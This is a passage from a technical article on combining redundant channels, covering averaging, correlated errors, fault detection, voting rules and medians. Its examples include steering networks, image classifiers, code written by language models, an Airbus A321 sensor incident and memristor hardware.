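The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the channels minus their disagreement, measured as their average squared deviation from the mean. If xᵢ is a channel's output, m is the mean, and T is the true value, this follows from writing xᵢ − T as (xᵢ − m) + (m − T), squaring it, and averaging over the channels. The cross term is zero because the deviations from the mean sum to zero.

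We can check this with the earlier steering outputs of 10.3, 9.9 and 11.8 degrees. The correct angle was 10, so the squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 3.24, which average 1.113. The outputs differ from their mean of 10.667 by 0.367, 0.767 and 1.133, and the squares of these deviations average 0.669. Subtracting 0.669 from 1.113 gives 0.444, the square of the mean's error of 0.667.

Because disagreement is never negative, the mean's squared error can't exceed the channels' average squared error. Beating that average is therefore a weak test of a combining rule. In this example, the mean is worse than both healthy networks, which were off by 0.3 and 0.1 degrees.

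Krogh and Vedelsby call the disagreement term "ambiguity". It can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't show how accurate the mean is. If the correct angle had been 12 degrees instead of 10, the disagreement would still be 0.669, but the channels' average squared error would be 2.447 and the mean's squared error 1.778. The mean's squared error can't be negative, so the channels' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Large disagreement therefore means large errors, but errors of any size are possible when disagreement is small.

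Averaging benefits from channels that are individually accurate and make different mistakes. Greater disagreement alone does not improve the mean. If the faulty network outputs 15.0 degrees instead of 11.8, the disagreement rises from 0.669 to 5.362, but the networks' average squared error rises by more, so the mean's squared error grows from 0.444 to 3.004.

### Why channels that err together also agree

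When the system subtracts one output from another, the shared part of the error disappears. The variance of the difference between two equally accurate channels is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

A higher correlation thus makes the mean less accurate and the outputs more similar. The next table shows both effects for two networks whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree, using a tolerance of 2 degrees.

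| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Comparisons that exceed the tolerance | Inputs on which the mean is more than 2° off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41° | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00° | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.45° | 0.0008% | 4.0% |

The mean of the networks in the bottom row is badly wrong eight or nine times as often as the mean of the independent networks, yet an engineer who looked only at the alarms would prefer the networks in the bottom row.

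Even at ρ = 0, if two channels are equally accurate and have normal errors, the difference between their outputs is statistically independent of the error of their mean, so close agreement doesn't show that the mean is accurate. Two networks that both err by 2 degrees to the left agree just as well as two that are exactly right. Agreement is still useful because it means a large fault in only one channel is unlikely.

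If two channels each err on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer for at most 1 input in 10,000, as stated earlier. If half of each channel's errors occur on the same inputs as the other's, and both then give the same wrong answer, they agree on a wrong answer for 1 input in 200. Requiring agreement then only halves the risk of relying on one channel, instead of reducing it a hundredfold. The usefulness of a redundant system therefore depends on how often its channels fail together, which has to be measured.

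### Separate teams, similar mistakes

The first well-known measurement concerned conventional software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption behind N-version programming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million tests. Individual versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

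The result was for one problem, and some proponents of N-version programming disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. Knight and Leveson themselves recommended that designers use N-version programming with care and include dependent errors when calculating its reliability.

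### Shared errors in image classifiers

Trained classifiers show the same pattern. Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained a convolutional network, a random forest and a support vector machine on the same images of handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, the network made 109 errors, the random forest 293 and the support vector machine 296. If these errors were independent, all three models would be expected to fail on about 0.1 images, but they all failed on 66. The 980 zeros mentioned earlier belong to this test set and were easier to classify than most of the other digits.

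The random forest also misclassified 82 (75%) of the 109 images the network misclassified. These overlaps made a majority vote worse than the network alone. At least two of the three classifiers were wrong on 193 images, which gives the vote an estimated reliability of 0.9807, compared with 0.9891 for the network. The usual formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts 0.9985 for the vote.

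By Machida's counts, the vote did worse than the network alone because it lost more correct answers than it gained. The vote corrects an error by the network only if both other classifiers are right, which happened on 20 images, and it loses a correct answer if both are wrong, which happened on 104. Machida concludes that different models are mainly useful for detecting errors, although a vote may still make sense when nobody knows in advance which model will be best.

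### Coverage and certainty for object detectors

A detector may find some objects in an image and miss others, so Nagao and Machida count errors object by object. For each image, they list the real objects and every false detection. *Coverage* is the share of this list that at least one detector gets right, and *certainty* is the share that all of them get right, both averaged over the images. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

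Coverage is an upper limit on the reliability of the combined output, because no voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed. Certainty is a lower limit for any rule that keeps what all detectors correctly agree on. The wider the gap between the two, the more the choice of rule can matter.

Nagao and Machida tested their measures on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For one detector, YOLOv8n, coverage and certainty were both 0.806. With five different detectors on the same images, coverage rose to 0.956 and certainty fell to 0.628. When they instead ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras mounted side by side, coverage rose to 0.903 and certainty fell to 0.687.

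False detections can raise coverage because they lengthen the list. Suppose one detector finds one of two objects, so its coverage is 0.5. A second detector finds the same object, misses the other and adds two false boxes. The list now has four entries, and the missed object is the only one that both detectors get wrong. Coverage rises to 0.75, although the second detector found no new objects. This may explain some of the improvement in the simulator.

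A high upper limit also doesn't guarantee a good result. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.522 on mean average precision, a common accuracy measure for detectors, and RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 0.588. When the system kept only objects that at least half of the detectors found, it scored 0.609 with four detectors and 0.559 with five. With five cameras the score dropped to 0.374.

### Which differences between models helped

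The table below compares one model's errors with the errors that all versions still shared after the researchers added more versions. The driving rows are calculated from coverage.

| Test | What the researchers varied | One model's errors | Errors common to all versions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Three learning algorithms | 1.09% | 0.66% | 39% |
| Digits | Three network architectures | 1.09% | 0.29% | 73% |
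| Digits | Four versions of each image | 1.09% | 0.43% | 61% |
| Traffic signs | Three learning algorithms | 5.2% | 3.4% | 34% |
| Traffic signs | Three network architectures | 5.2% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Traffic signs | Four versions of each image | 5.2% | 3.5% | 33% |
| Simulated driving | Five detectors | 19.4% | 4.4% | 77% |
| Simulated driving | Five camera positions | 19.4% | 9.7% | 50% |

Adding a version can never increase the number of errors common to all versions, so the differences between rows are more informative than the reductions themselves. Changing the model's architecture helped most in all three tests. On the digits, part of that advantage came from one added network being more accurate than the original, with 89 errors instead of 109. The cameras were at a disadvantage because Nagao and Machida scored all of them against the objects as the centre camera saw them.

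The architectures have to be substantially different. Three versions of YOLO had 13.1% of errors in common, while two less similar detectors, FCOS and SSD, had 7.1%. For a third detector, Nagao and Machida recommend one that has low certainty when paired with each of the existing two, because high coverage in pairs does not show that the third will find what the first two both miss.

Altering the input requires no second model. Machida shifted each image by two pixels, rotated it by 20 degrees or added noise, and ran the same network on the original and the altered images. But the alterations also cause errors. Of 45 stop signs, the network classified only 13 correctly in all four versions, and it misclassified three in every version. The system would have had many more disagreements to resolve, but it would not have recognised any more stop signs.

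None of these tests measured the effect of training the models on separate data. Machida points out that developers usually use all the available data to train the best possible model, which leaves little for an independent second one. Varying the architecture can't be expected to correct a mistake that every model learns from the training labels. Deliberately altered inputs can also cause errors in several models at once.

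### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. The redundant channels here are the programs, so the study measures shared mistakes in code rather than in estimates of a physical quantity.

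For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, the expected overlap is 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 tests. If they fail the same three, the overlap is 3.0 standard deviations above that expectation. Averaged over all pairs, the overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, where a second program would be especially useful.

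This calculation treats all tests in a category as equally hard. Some of the overlap may exist because certain tests are hard for any program, rather than because the models reason alike. This makes little practical difference to a redundant system, since the programs still fail together.

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. The average program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, a vote of three 90%, and a vote of five 91%. The votes of three and five achieved only 0.43 and 0.44, respectively, of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The next table shows how this fraction depended on what the programs in a vote of three shared.

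| What the researchers varied | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, while using different prompts made little difference. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible improvement with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which reached 0.98.

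Programs can also fail in different ways because of the same fault. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They determined the layout of a grid from overall quantities such as its dimensions and ignored where the values were. An automatic comparison would have counted many of these programs as failing differently.

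The study did not include the largest models available. Stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models, so the exact fractions will probably change as models improve. The study's programming problems were also precisely specified, and Nogueira and colleagues expect independence to be harder to achieve in ordinary software, where requirements are often ambiguous.

### Two frozen sensors and a correct third

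An incident on an Airbus A321 shows how shared errors can undermine a comparison between conventional sensors. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes a flight from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight-control computers lower the nose when the measured angle reaches a limit.

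The aircraft took off in rain. During the climb, two of its three sensors froze, and their recorded values stayed at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The computers checked each sensor against the mean of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this check, the computers used only those two in further calculations.

The limit falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the aircraft reached Mach 0.675, the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, and the angle calculated from the frozen sensors was 0.3 degrees above it. The co-pilot had noticed an irregularity in the speed display and switched off the autopilot. The computers then lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute while the co-pilot pulled back on the stick. The captain took over and levelled off by pulling the stick all the way back.

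About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working. Sensor 3 had therefore not caused the descent, but its correct values had not prevented it either. Suppose the true angle was 2.0 degrees and the two frozen sensors read 4.2 and 4.6. The mean of the three readings is 3.6, so the frozen sensors deviate from it by 0.6 and 1.0 degrees and the correct one by 1.6. When two of three channels are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, the correct one is always furthest from the mean.

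The crew also received a failure message for the wrong sensor, sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew switched it off, saw no difference, and switched it on again. The technicians then looked at the values from all three sensors and suspected that the first two were frozen. Almost an hour after the descent, the crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection. Until then, they had to pull back on the stick constantly to stay level. The aircraft landed safely.

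Two of these sensors had failed together before. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes an Airbus A320 that crashed into the sea off Canet-Plage in 2008. Its sensors 1 and 2 had stopped moving in level flight, and the crew lost control while checking its stall protection. All seven people on board died. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring flight-control software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

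### Errors that only an outside reference can reveal

If every output shifts by the same amount, the differences between them do not change, so comparing the outputs with each other, or with their mean or median, cannot detect the shift. Frozen sensors are slightly easier to detect, because a reading that stays constant while the aircraft manoeuvres is suspicious. When outputs share a bias but still rise and fall with the true value, there is no such sign, and detecting the bias requires information from outside the set.

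The A321 had such information. In steady flight, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch (how far the nose points above the horizon) minus the angle at which the aircraft is climbing. During the descent, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft was losing 4,000 feet per minute at about Mach 0.7, so it was descending at roughly 5.5 degrees and its angle of attack was near 2 degrees. This estimate is rough because it ignores vertical wind and the manoeuvre itself, but it is less than half of what the frozen sensors showed.

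For learned models, the reference could be another kind of sensor or a physical calculation, as in a Boeing patent that compares a combined estimate with a conventional one. If several camera networks overestimate distances in fog, a radar measurement can expose the error, but another camera network trained on the same recordings probably can't. People can also check a sample of outputs afterwards, which may uncover a shared bias, but too late to correct the steering on that drive.

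An outside reference is often less precise than the channels it checks, which limits the errors it can find. Suppose the mean of healthy steering networks is within 1 degree of the truth and a simple calculation from the map is within 3. The check then allows the two to differ by up to 4 degrees, the sum of these bounds. If the calculation is off by 3 degrees, a shared error of up to 7 degrees in the same direction can pass.

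## How a faulty channel passes into the mean and stays hidden

A fault in a single channel should be easier to find than a shared error, because the faulty channel's output differs from those of the healthy channels. But any comparison between channels has to allow for normal errors, so a fault small enough to look like a normal error enters the mean undetected.

### How far one fault moves the mean

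If a fault makes one of n channels output a value d too high, the mean of the outputs rises by d/n. In the earlier steering example, the faulty network was 1.8 degrees too high, which added 0.6 degrees to the error of the mean. The healthy networks' errors of +0.3 and −0.1 degrees added another 0.07.

The value of d is unavailable to a running system, but the system can calculate the channel's residual r, here the difference between the channel's output and the mean of the others. Including the channel moves the combined output by r/n. The healthy networks averaged 10.1 degrees and the faulty one was 1.7 degrees above that, so including it raised the combined output by 0.57 degrees, to 10.67.

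Averaging n outputs divides a faulty network's error by n but doesn't limit it. If one of three networks is off by 300 degrees, the mean still moves by 100 degrees. Only comparing the outputs sets a limit, by rejecting those that are too far from the rest.

### The largest error that can pass

With one fault, the mean is furthest off in the case described earlier, in which every healthy channel errs by δ and the faulty one by 3δ in the same direction. The error of the mean is then

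((n − 1)δ + 3δ)/n = δ(1 + 2/n)

With three channels, the mean can be off by 1.67δ without triggering an alarm. In the earlier example, the correct angle was 10 degrees, δ was 1 degree, and the networks output 11, 11 and 13. The car steers by the mean, 11.67 degrees, and no alarm sounds. Either healthy network alone would have been 1 degree off, and so would the median of the three.

| Channels | Largest error of the mean with one undetected fault |
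|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00δ |
| 3 | 1.67δ |
| 4 | 1.50δ |
| 5 | 1.40δ |
| 10 | 1.20δ |

In the example with 11, 11 and 13, the healthy networks' errors account for 1 degree of the 1.67-degree error in the mean, and the fault accounts for the other 0.67. If both healthy networks had been exactly right, the faulty one could not have exceeded 12 degrees without triggering an alarm, and the mean would have been at most 10.67. An undetected fault cannot move the output more than 2δ/n from the mean of the healthy channels. With three channels, this limit is less than the error a healthy channel may have.

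This limit depends on the tolerance being 2δ. With a wider tolerance τ, the mean can be off by up to δ + τ/n. If one badly labelled image had widened the tolerance to 12 degrees, as in the earlier example, and the correct steering angle was 10 degrees, two networks could output 11 degrees and a faulty one 23. The car would then steer by 15 degrees.

### The jump when a channel drops out

Many faults grow slowly, for example as a camera works loose. The next table shows the third network's output drifting this way while the two healthy networks stay at 10.3 and 9.9 degrees. The system averages all three outputs if every pair agrees within 2 degrees, and otherwise averages the closest pair.

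| Drifting network | Largest difference between two outputs | Networks in the mean | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0° | 0.4° | 3 | 10.07° |
| 11.0° | 1.1° | 3 | 10.40° |
| 11.9° | 2.0° | 3 | 10.70° |
| 12.0° | 2.1° | 2 | 10.10° |
| 15.0° | 5.1° | 2 | 10.10° |

The output follows the drifting network at a third of its speed and then falls by 0.6 degrees in a single step, although the road and the healthy outputs have not changed. At 20 readings per second, the controller receives a steering angle that is changing by 12 degrees per second. A sudden large fault causes almost no jump. If the third network had gone straight from 10.0 to 15.0 degrees, the output would have moved by only 0.03 degrees, because the fault would not have entered the mean.

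If the drifting output also fluctuates, it can cross the limit many times, and the steering angle jumps by 0.6 degrees each time. If the system waited for several bad readings before dropping a channel, those readings would stay in the mean, and a network that suddenly output 25 degrees would pull the steering angle 5 degrees off for the whole delay. It is safer to leave out each bad reading immediately and wait only before declaring the channel faulty. AP and colleagues make this distinction for their avionics voter, which must keep transient errors away from the controller and isolate only permanently faulty units. A designer can also soften the jump by reducing a dropped channel's weight over several readings, if the channel is only slightly outside the tolerance.

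Some rules can put a rejected channel back into the mean. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) defines a voter for three conventional sensor readings. The voter outputs the mean of all three if they all agree and the midpoint of the agreeing pair if exactly one pair agrees. If no pair agrees, it goes back to the mean of all three so that the controller still gets a value.

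Suppose this voter has a tolerance of 2 degrees and receives readings of 10, 12 and 20. It outputs 11, the midpoint of the first two. If the second reading rises to 12.1, no pair agrees, so the voter averages all three readings equally, including the 20, and its output jumps to 14.03.

The definition also doesn't specify an output when only two of the three pairs agree. A drifting channel usually passes through this state. At 12.0 degrees, the drifting network in the table still agrees with the one at 10.3 but no longer with the one at 9.9. A program that kept all three until the drifting network disagreed with both others would delay the jump and increase it to 0.73 degrees.

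### What the mean leaves out

Three outputs contain the same information as their mean together with two differences. From the mean m = 10.667 and the differences x₁ − x₂ = 0.4 and x₁ − x₃ = −1.5, we can recover the first output:

x₁ = m + [(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ − x₃)]/3 = 10.667 − 1.1/3 = 10.3

Subtracting the differences from x₁ then gives the other two outputs, 9.9 and 11.8. The third difference, x₂ − x₃, adds no information because it follows from the first two. In general, n outputs are equivalent to their mean and n − 1 independent differences.

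A system that stores only the mean cannot recover the individual outputs. Three networks that all output 10.667 degrees have the same mean as three that output 10.3, 9.9 and 11.8, or 5, 5 and 22. Only the differences between outputs show that one channel disagrees with the rest, while an error shared by all the channels affects only the mean, so a system needs both to look for both kinds of fault.

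Averaging hides a fault if the system discards the differences between the outputs or checks only the mean. Comparing the outputs before averaging doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the car stores only that all three networks agreed, it loses the record that one of them was 1.7 degrees above the others, and nobody can then tell whether that was a single bad reading or the thousandth in a row. Storing all three outputs takes less than a megabyte per hour, at four bytes per output and 20 readings per second.

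### Testing the mean and testing the channel

A test on the mean is poor at detecting a fault in a single channel, even with a perfect reference. Suppose the channels' errors without a fault are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and a fault adds a constant d to one channel. The system could compare the mean with the true value, or compare the faulty channel with the mean of the others. The signal-to-noise ratio of each test is the shift the fault causes in the tested quantity, divided by that quantity's standard deviation when all channels are healthy.

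| Tested quantity | Shift caused by the fault | Normal standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus true value | d/n | σ/√n | d/(σ√n) |
| Faulty channel minus mean of the others | d | σ√(n/(n − 1)) | (d/σ)√((n − 1)/n) |

The fault-to-noise ratio in the residual is √(n − 1) times the ratio in the mean. Averaging n channels divides the noise by √n but divides a fault in one channel by n. Adding channels therefore makes the fault harder to see in the mean but easier to see in the residual, where the mean of the other channels becomes a less noisy reference.

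The next table applies this to the fault from the earlier false-alarm table, a 2.5-degree offset in a network whose normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Each test raises an alarm at three standard deviations, so each has a false-alarm rate of 0.27%.

| Channels | Readings in which the test on the mean detects the fault | Readings in which the residual test detects it |
|---|---|---|
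| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 45% | 86% |
| 5 | 22% | 93% |
| 10 | 8% | 96% |

The residual test has an advantage here because it is applied only to the faulty channel. In a real system, the faulty channel isn't known in advance, so every channel has to be tested. With three channels, the limit would have to rise to about 3.3 standard deviations to keep the total false alarm rate at 0.27%. The residual test would still detect the fault in 78% of readings.

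This comparison favors the test on the mean because it assumes an exact reference, which no real system has. If the reference has an error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the signal-to-noise ratio for three channels falls from 2.9 to 0.8, and the test detects the fault in about 1% of readings.

The result reverses for a shared error. If all three networks shift by 2.5 degrees, their residuals stay the same, but the mean is 8.7 standard deviations from an exact reference. A system with a good outside reference should therefore test both the residuals and the mean.

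### Averaging first and comparing afterwards

*Machine-learning-based flight data parameter estimation* (Meves and Leguizamo, 2026), a Boeing patent, describes a system that combines several models' outputs before it checks the result. Sensors on an aircraft measure the air flowing past, including its pressure and temperature. Several regression models use these measurements to estimate the same quantity, such as the angle of attack, and an "ensembler" combines their estimates. The system then compares the combined value with one that the primary flight computer has calculated by conventional means, and can use the result to warn the pilots.

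The patent's claims, which define its legal scope, do not specify how the ensembler combines the estimates. It could use a mean, a weighted mean, a median or another trained model. If it gives one model a weight w, a fault of d in that model moves the combined value by wd, or d/n if all n models have equal weight. The claims neither require nor rule out comparing the models with each other.

Suppose that the ensembler takes the plain mean of three models, and that each healthy model and the conventional value are within 0.5 degrees of the true angle of attack. The system then has to allow a difference of 1 degree between the mean and the conventional value. If the conventional value and two of the models are exactly right, the third model can be 3 degrees off before the check raises an alarm. Comparing the models with each other would have found the fault at just over 1 degree. An alarm from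 the check on the mean also doesn't show whether the conventional value or one of the models is wrong.

This order makes sense if the main purpose is to check the conventional value. The mean of several models is a steadier reference than any one of them, and it might expose frozen sensors like those on the A321. This works only if the models do not depend too heavily on the frozen sensors. Meves and Leguizamo include versions where the models use different measurements or architectures, or where at least one also uses inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's motion. The patent describes a design, and its claims give no test results. Also comparing the individual models before the ensembler combines them would keep these benefits and make a single faulty model easier to find.

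### Averaging copies inside a network

Some hardware designs average redundant copies within the network, where there may be no separate outputs to compare. A memristor is an electrical component whose conductance is set by a voltage and then stays at that value. In a grid of memristors, each conductance represents one of a network's weights. The inputs arrive as voltages, and the current flowing out of each row is the sum of the products of inputs and weights. The memristors vary slightly, and some are stuck at one conductance.

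Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, write each layer of a trained network to the memristor grid several times and average the currents from corresponding rows. They first measure which devices are stuck and mark the affected rows, which the system then leaves out of the average. The method therefore keeps a record of faulty copies, but it finds them by testing the hardware rather than by comparing outputs.

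In a simulation with stuck but otherwise perfect devices, the network matched its software version with up to 35% of devices stuck. At 40%, the system sometimes found no sound copy of a row, and accuracy then fell well below that of a simple linear classifier. Each row in the layer where this happened has 12 devices. With 35% of devices stuck, about 1 row position in 180 has no stuck devices, and at 40% only about 1 in 460 does.

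That simulation used one sound copy of each row, so it involved no averaging. The network tolerated stuck devices because the system avoided them. Averaging helped in a separate experiment on a real chip with 20,000 devices, where it reduced the variation among working devices while a separate step dealt with the faults. With one sound copy per row, the network did worse than the linear classifier. With three, it came within one percentage point of the software version, and averaging more copies hardly helped. Overall, the method raised accuracy from 61% to 72%.

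In *XBTorch*, Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues (2026) describe a later simulation that comes closer to averaging without any check. They stored copies of a handwritten-digit recognition network on a simulated grid and averaged the currents across all the copies. With 20% of devices stuck, averaging raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%, within 5% of the result without stuck devices. They do not say whether the system masked the stuck rows or kept a list of them.

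| Simulation | Devices stuck | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousuf and colleagues, 2024 | up to 35% | one sound copy of each row | same as software |
| Yousuf and colleagues, 2024 | 40% | some rows without a sound copy | below a linear classifier when this happened |
| Yousuf and colleagues, 2026 | 20% | before averaging copies | below 40% |
| Yousuf and colleagues, 2026 | 20% | after averaging copies | above 80% |

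The two simulations used different tasks, so their accuracies are not directly comparable, but the second is still good evidence that dilution can work. If a system stores each weight six times and 20% of devices are stuck at random, about three quarters of the weights have at least one stuck copy, but only 10% have three or more. Most weights are then slightly wrong and few are badly wrong, which a network can often tolerate.

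Without a record of faults, a grid's accuracy doesn't show how many more it can tolerate. A grid with 5% of its devices stuck and one with 15% stuck might both seem to work well, though the second is much closer to failing. An older design, described by Joksas and colleagues in *Committee machines* (2020), averages the outputs of whole networks running on memristors, so each network can be checked separately. They suggest disabling a network if its accuracy on verification data becomes unacceptable. This requires labelled test data and separate access to each network's output, and averaging inside the layers does not provide that access.

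### When repeated averaging removes the dilution

The d/n rule applies when the system takes the mean once. In some distributed systems with no central voter, each computer, or node, starts with its own value and repeatedly averages it with the values its neighbours send, until all the nodes hold nearly the same number. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García (2024), in *Invariant Properties of Linear-Iterative Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Application to Error Detection*, point out that a single faulty node can determine the final result. Their work concerns distributed computing in general, not learned models.

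Suppose three nodes start at 10, 10 and 13, and the third is stuck and keeps sending 13. In the first round, the other two average all three values and move to 11. They reach 11.67 in the second round, 12.11 in the third and 12.95 in the tenth. Averaging once passes on only a third of the error, but repeated averaging passes on almost all of it. The nodes also end up in close agreement, so comparing their final values would not reveal the fault.

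Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García detect such errors by keeping running totals of what each node has sent and received. If a node follows the rules, its current value plus everything it has sent, minus everything it has received, always equals its starting value. In the example, each node sends a third of its value to each of the others. In the first round, the stuck node sends 8.67 in total and receives 6.67. It should move to 11, which would give 11 + 8.67 − 6.67 = 13. Because it stays at 13, the total is 15 instead, which reveals the fault. A node can check a neighbour this way using information from that neighbour's own neighbours, so no node needs to see the whole system.

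The check verifies the calculation but not the measurement, so a node that starts with a wrong value of 13 but averages correctly passes every time. The final result is then the ordinary mean, which includes a third of that node's error. Finding the fault requires the starting values.

### When to leave a small fault in the mean

Excluding a slightly faulty channel can make the output worse, because the mean then has one channel fewer to reduce the random errors. If the normal errors are independent and one channel has an offset d, the mean of all n channels has a mean squared error of σ²/n + d²/n². Without the faulty channel, the error is σ²/(n − 1). Keeping the channel gives the more accurate output if

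|d| < σ√(n/(n − 1))

For three networks with σ = 0.5 degrees, the limit is 0.61 degrees. A fault smaller than this adds less error to the mean than removing the channel would. Positive correlation between the channels' errors lowers the limit, because an additional channel then removes less random error. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.19 degrees.

The limit of 0.61 degrees is also the normal standard deviation of the residual, so an alarm set at three standard deviations triggers at 1.84 degrees. Faults between these two values make the mean less accurate, but a single reading reveals them less than half the time. At the upper end, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the mean is 0.68 degrees, compared with 0.35 without the faulty channel. A car that stays in its lane with steering errors of 2 degrees can tolerate the worst case of 1.67, but a car that can tolerate only 1.5 degrees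 needs a fourth network, more accurate networks or a different combining rule.

Excluding channels too readily also reduces availability, the share of time the system can provide its output. In the earlier table of false alarms, a tolerance of 2.12 degrees produced about 194 false alarms per hour for one pair of healthy networks. If every alarm removed a network permanently, three healthy networks would drop to two in less than ten seconds on average. About 19 seconds later, the remaining two would disagree, with no way to tell which one to trust. The system would then have to stop or guess, even though no network was faulty.

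Excluding a channel is easier to justify when the gap is well beyond the tolerance, when the residual keeps growing, or when enough channels remain to identify the next fault. The case for keeping a channel in the mean depends on its fault staying small and remaining the only one. If a second of the three steering networks also drifted to 13 degrees while the healthy one was at 11, all three would still agree, and the mean would be 2.33 degrees off.

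## Medians, trimmed means and weighted means compared with the plain mean

When one of three networks has an undetected fault, their mean can be 1.67 degrees off even though both healthy networks are within 1 degree of the truth. Other rules can do better with the same three outputs, but most of them are less accurate than the mean when all three networks are healthy, or sometimes give no output.

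### The same outputs under different rules

The plain mean includes every output, while the mean of the consistent set leaves out those that disagree. Another option is the median, which control engineers call mid-value selection. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and the k lowest outputs and averages the rest. With three outputs and k = 1, only the middle one remains, so the trimmed mean is the median.

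A weighted mean multiplies each output xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. The weights can depend on each channel's past accuracy or on how well it currently agrees with the others. A system can also pass on one channel's output unchanged, or return no answer when the channels disagree.

The table applies these rules to the earlier steering examples. The correct angle is 10 degrees, the tolerance is 2 degrees, and the third network is faulty.

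| Rule | 10.3, 9.9, 15.0 | 10.3, 9.9, 11.8 | 11, 11, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 11.73 | 10.67 | 11.67 |
| Mean of the consistent set | 10.10 | 10.67 | 11.67 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 10.30 | 10.30 | 11.00 |
| Past accuracy, faulty network has the worst record (weights 2:2:1) | 11.08 | 10.44 | 11.40 |
| Past accuracy, faulty network has the best record (weights 1:1:2) | 12.55 | 10.95 | 12.00 |
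| Current agreement | 10.66 | 10.57 | 11.50 |
| Selection of one agreeing network | 9.9 or 10.3 | 9.9, 10.3 or 11.8 | 11 or 13 |
| Mean, but only if all three agree | none | 10.67 | 11.67 |

The mean of the consistent set is the best average when the fault is large enough for the faulty output to be excluded. When the faulty output is within the tolerance, the median does better than any of the averages. Weighting the networks by past accuracy can help or harm, depending on which network fails.

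### Why one fault cannot carry the median away

Suppose three channels produce two healthy outputs, a and b, with a ≤ b, and one faulty output, z. The median is a if z is below a, b if z is above b, and z otherwise. It therefore always lies between the two healthy outputs, and its error is at most δ. This requires no tolerance and holds for a fault of any size. Even if the third network were 300 degrees too high, the median would still be 10.3.

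A fault still affects the median of three outputs. When the faulty output is above both healthy ones, the median is the higher healthy output, and a lasting fault makes this happen at nearly every reading. If healthy errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the median is then 0.56σ too high on average, and its root-mean-square error is σ, the same as a single healthy network's.

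The next table gives the root-mean-square error in degrees for σ = 0.5, when one network has a constant offset. The last column gives the error for a system that knows which network to leave out.

| Offset of one network | Mean of three | Median | Mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5° | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 1.0° | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2.0° | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
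| 5.0° | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The plain mean is more accurate than the median until the offset reaches about 1.1 degrees. Beyond that the median is better, but excluding the faulty network and averaging the other two is better still.

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, suggested thinking of rules for rejecting outliers as insurance policies rather than significance tests. The median can be seen the same way, with the premium being its extra variance when no network is faulty. For three healthy networks whose errors are independent and normal with variance σ², the median has a variance of 0.449σ², compared with 0.333σ² for the mean, so the premium is 35%. It rises to 43% with five networks and approaches 57% as their number grows.

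A trimmed mean increases the variance less than a median does. When it drops the highest and lowest of five outputs, its variance is 0.227σ², only 14% above the plain mean's 0.2σ². If five networks output 9.7, 9.9, 10.3, 10.4 and 15.0 degrees, the plain mean is 11.06, the median is 10.3, and the trimmed mean is 10.2.

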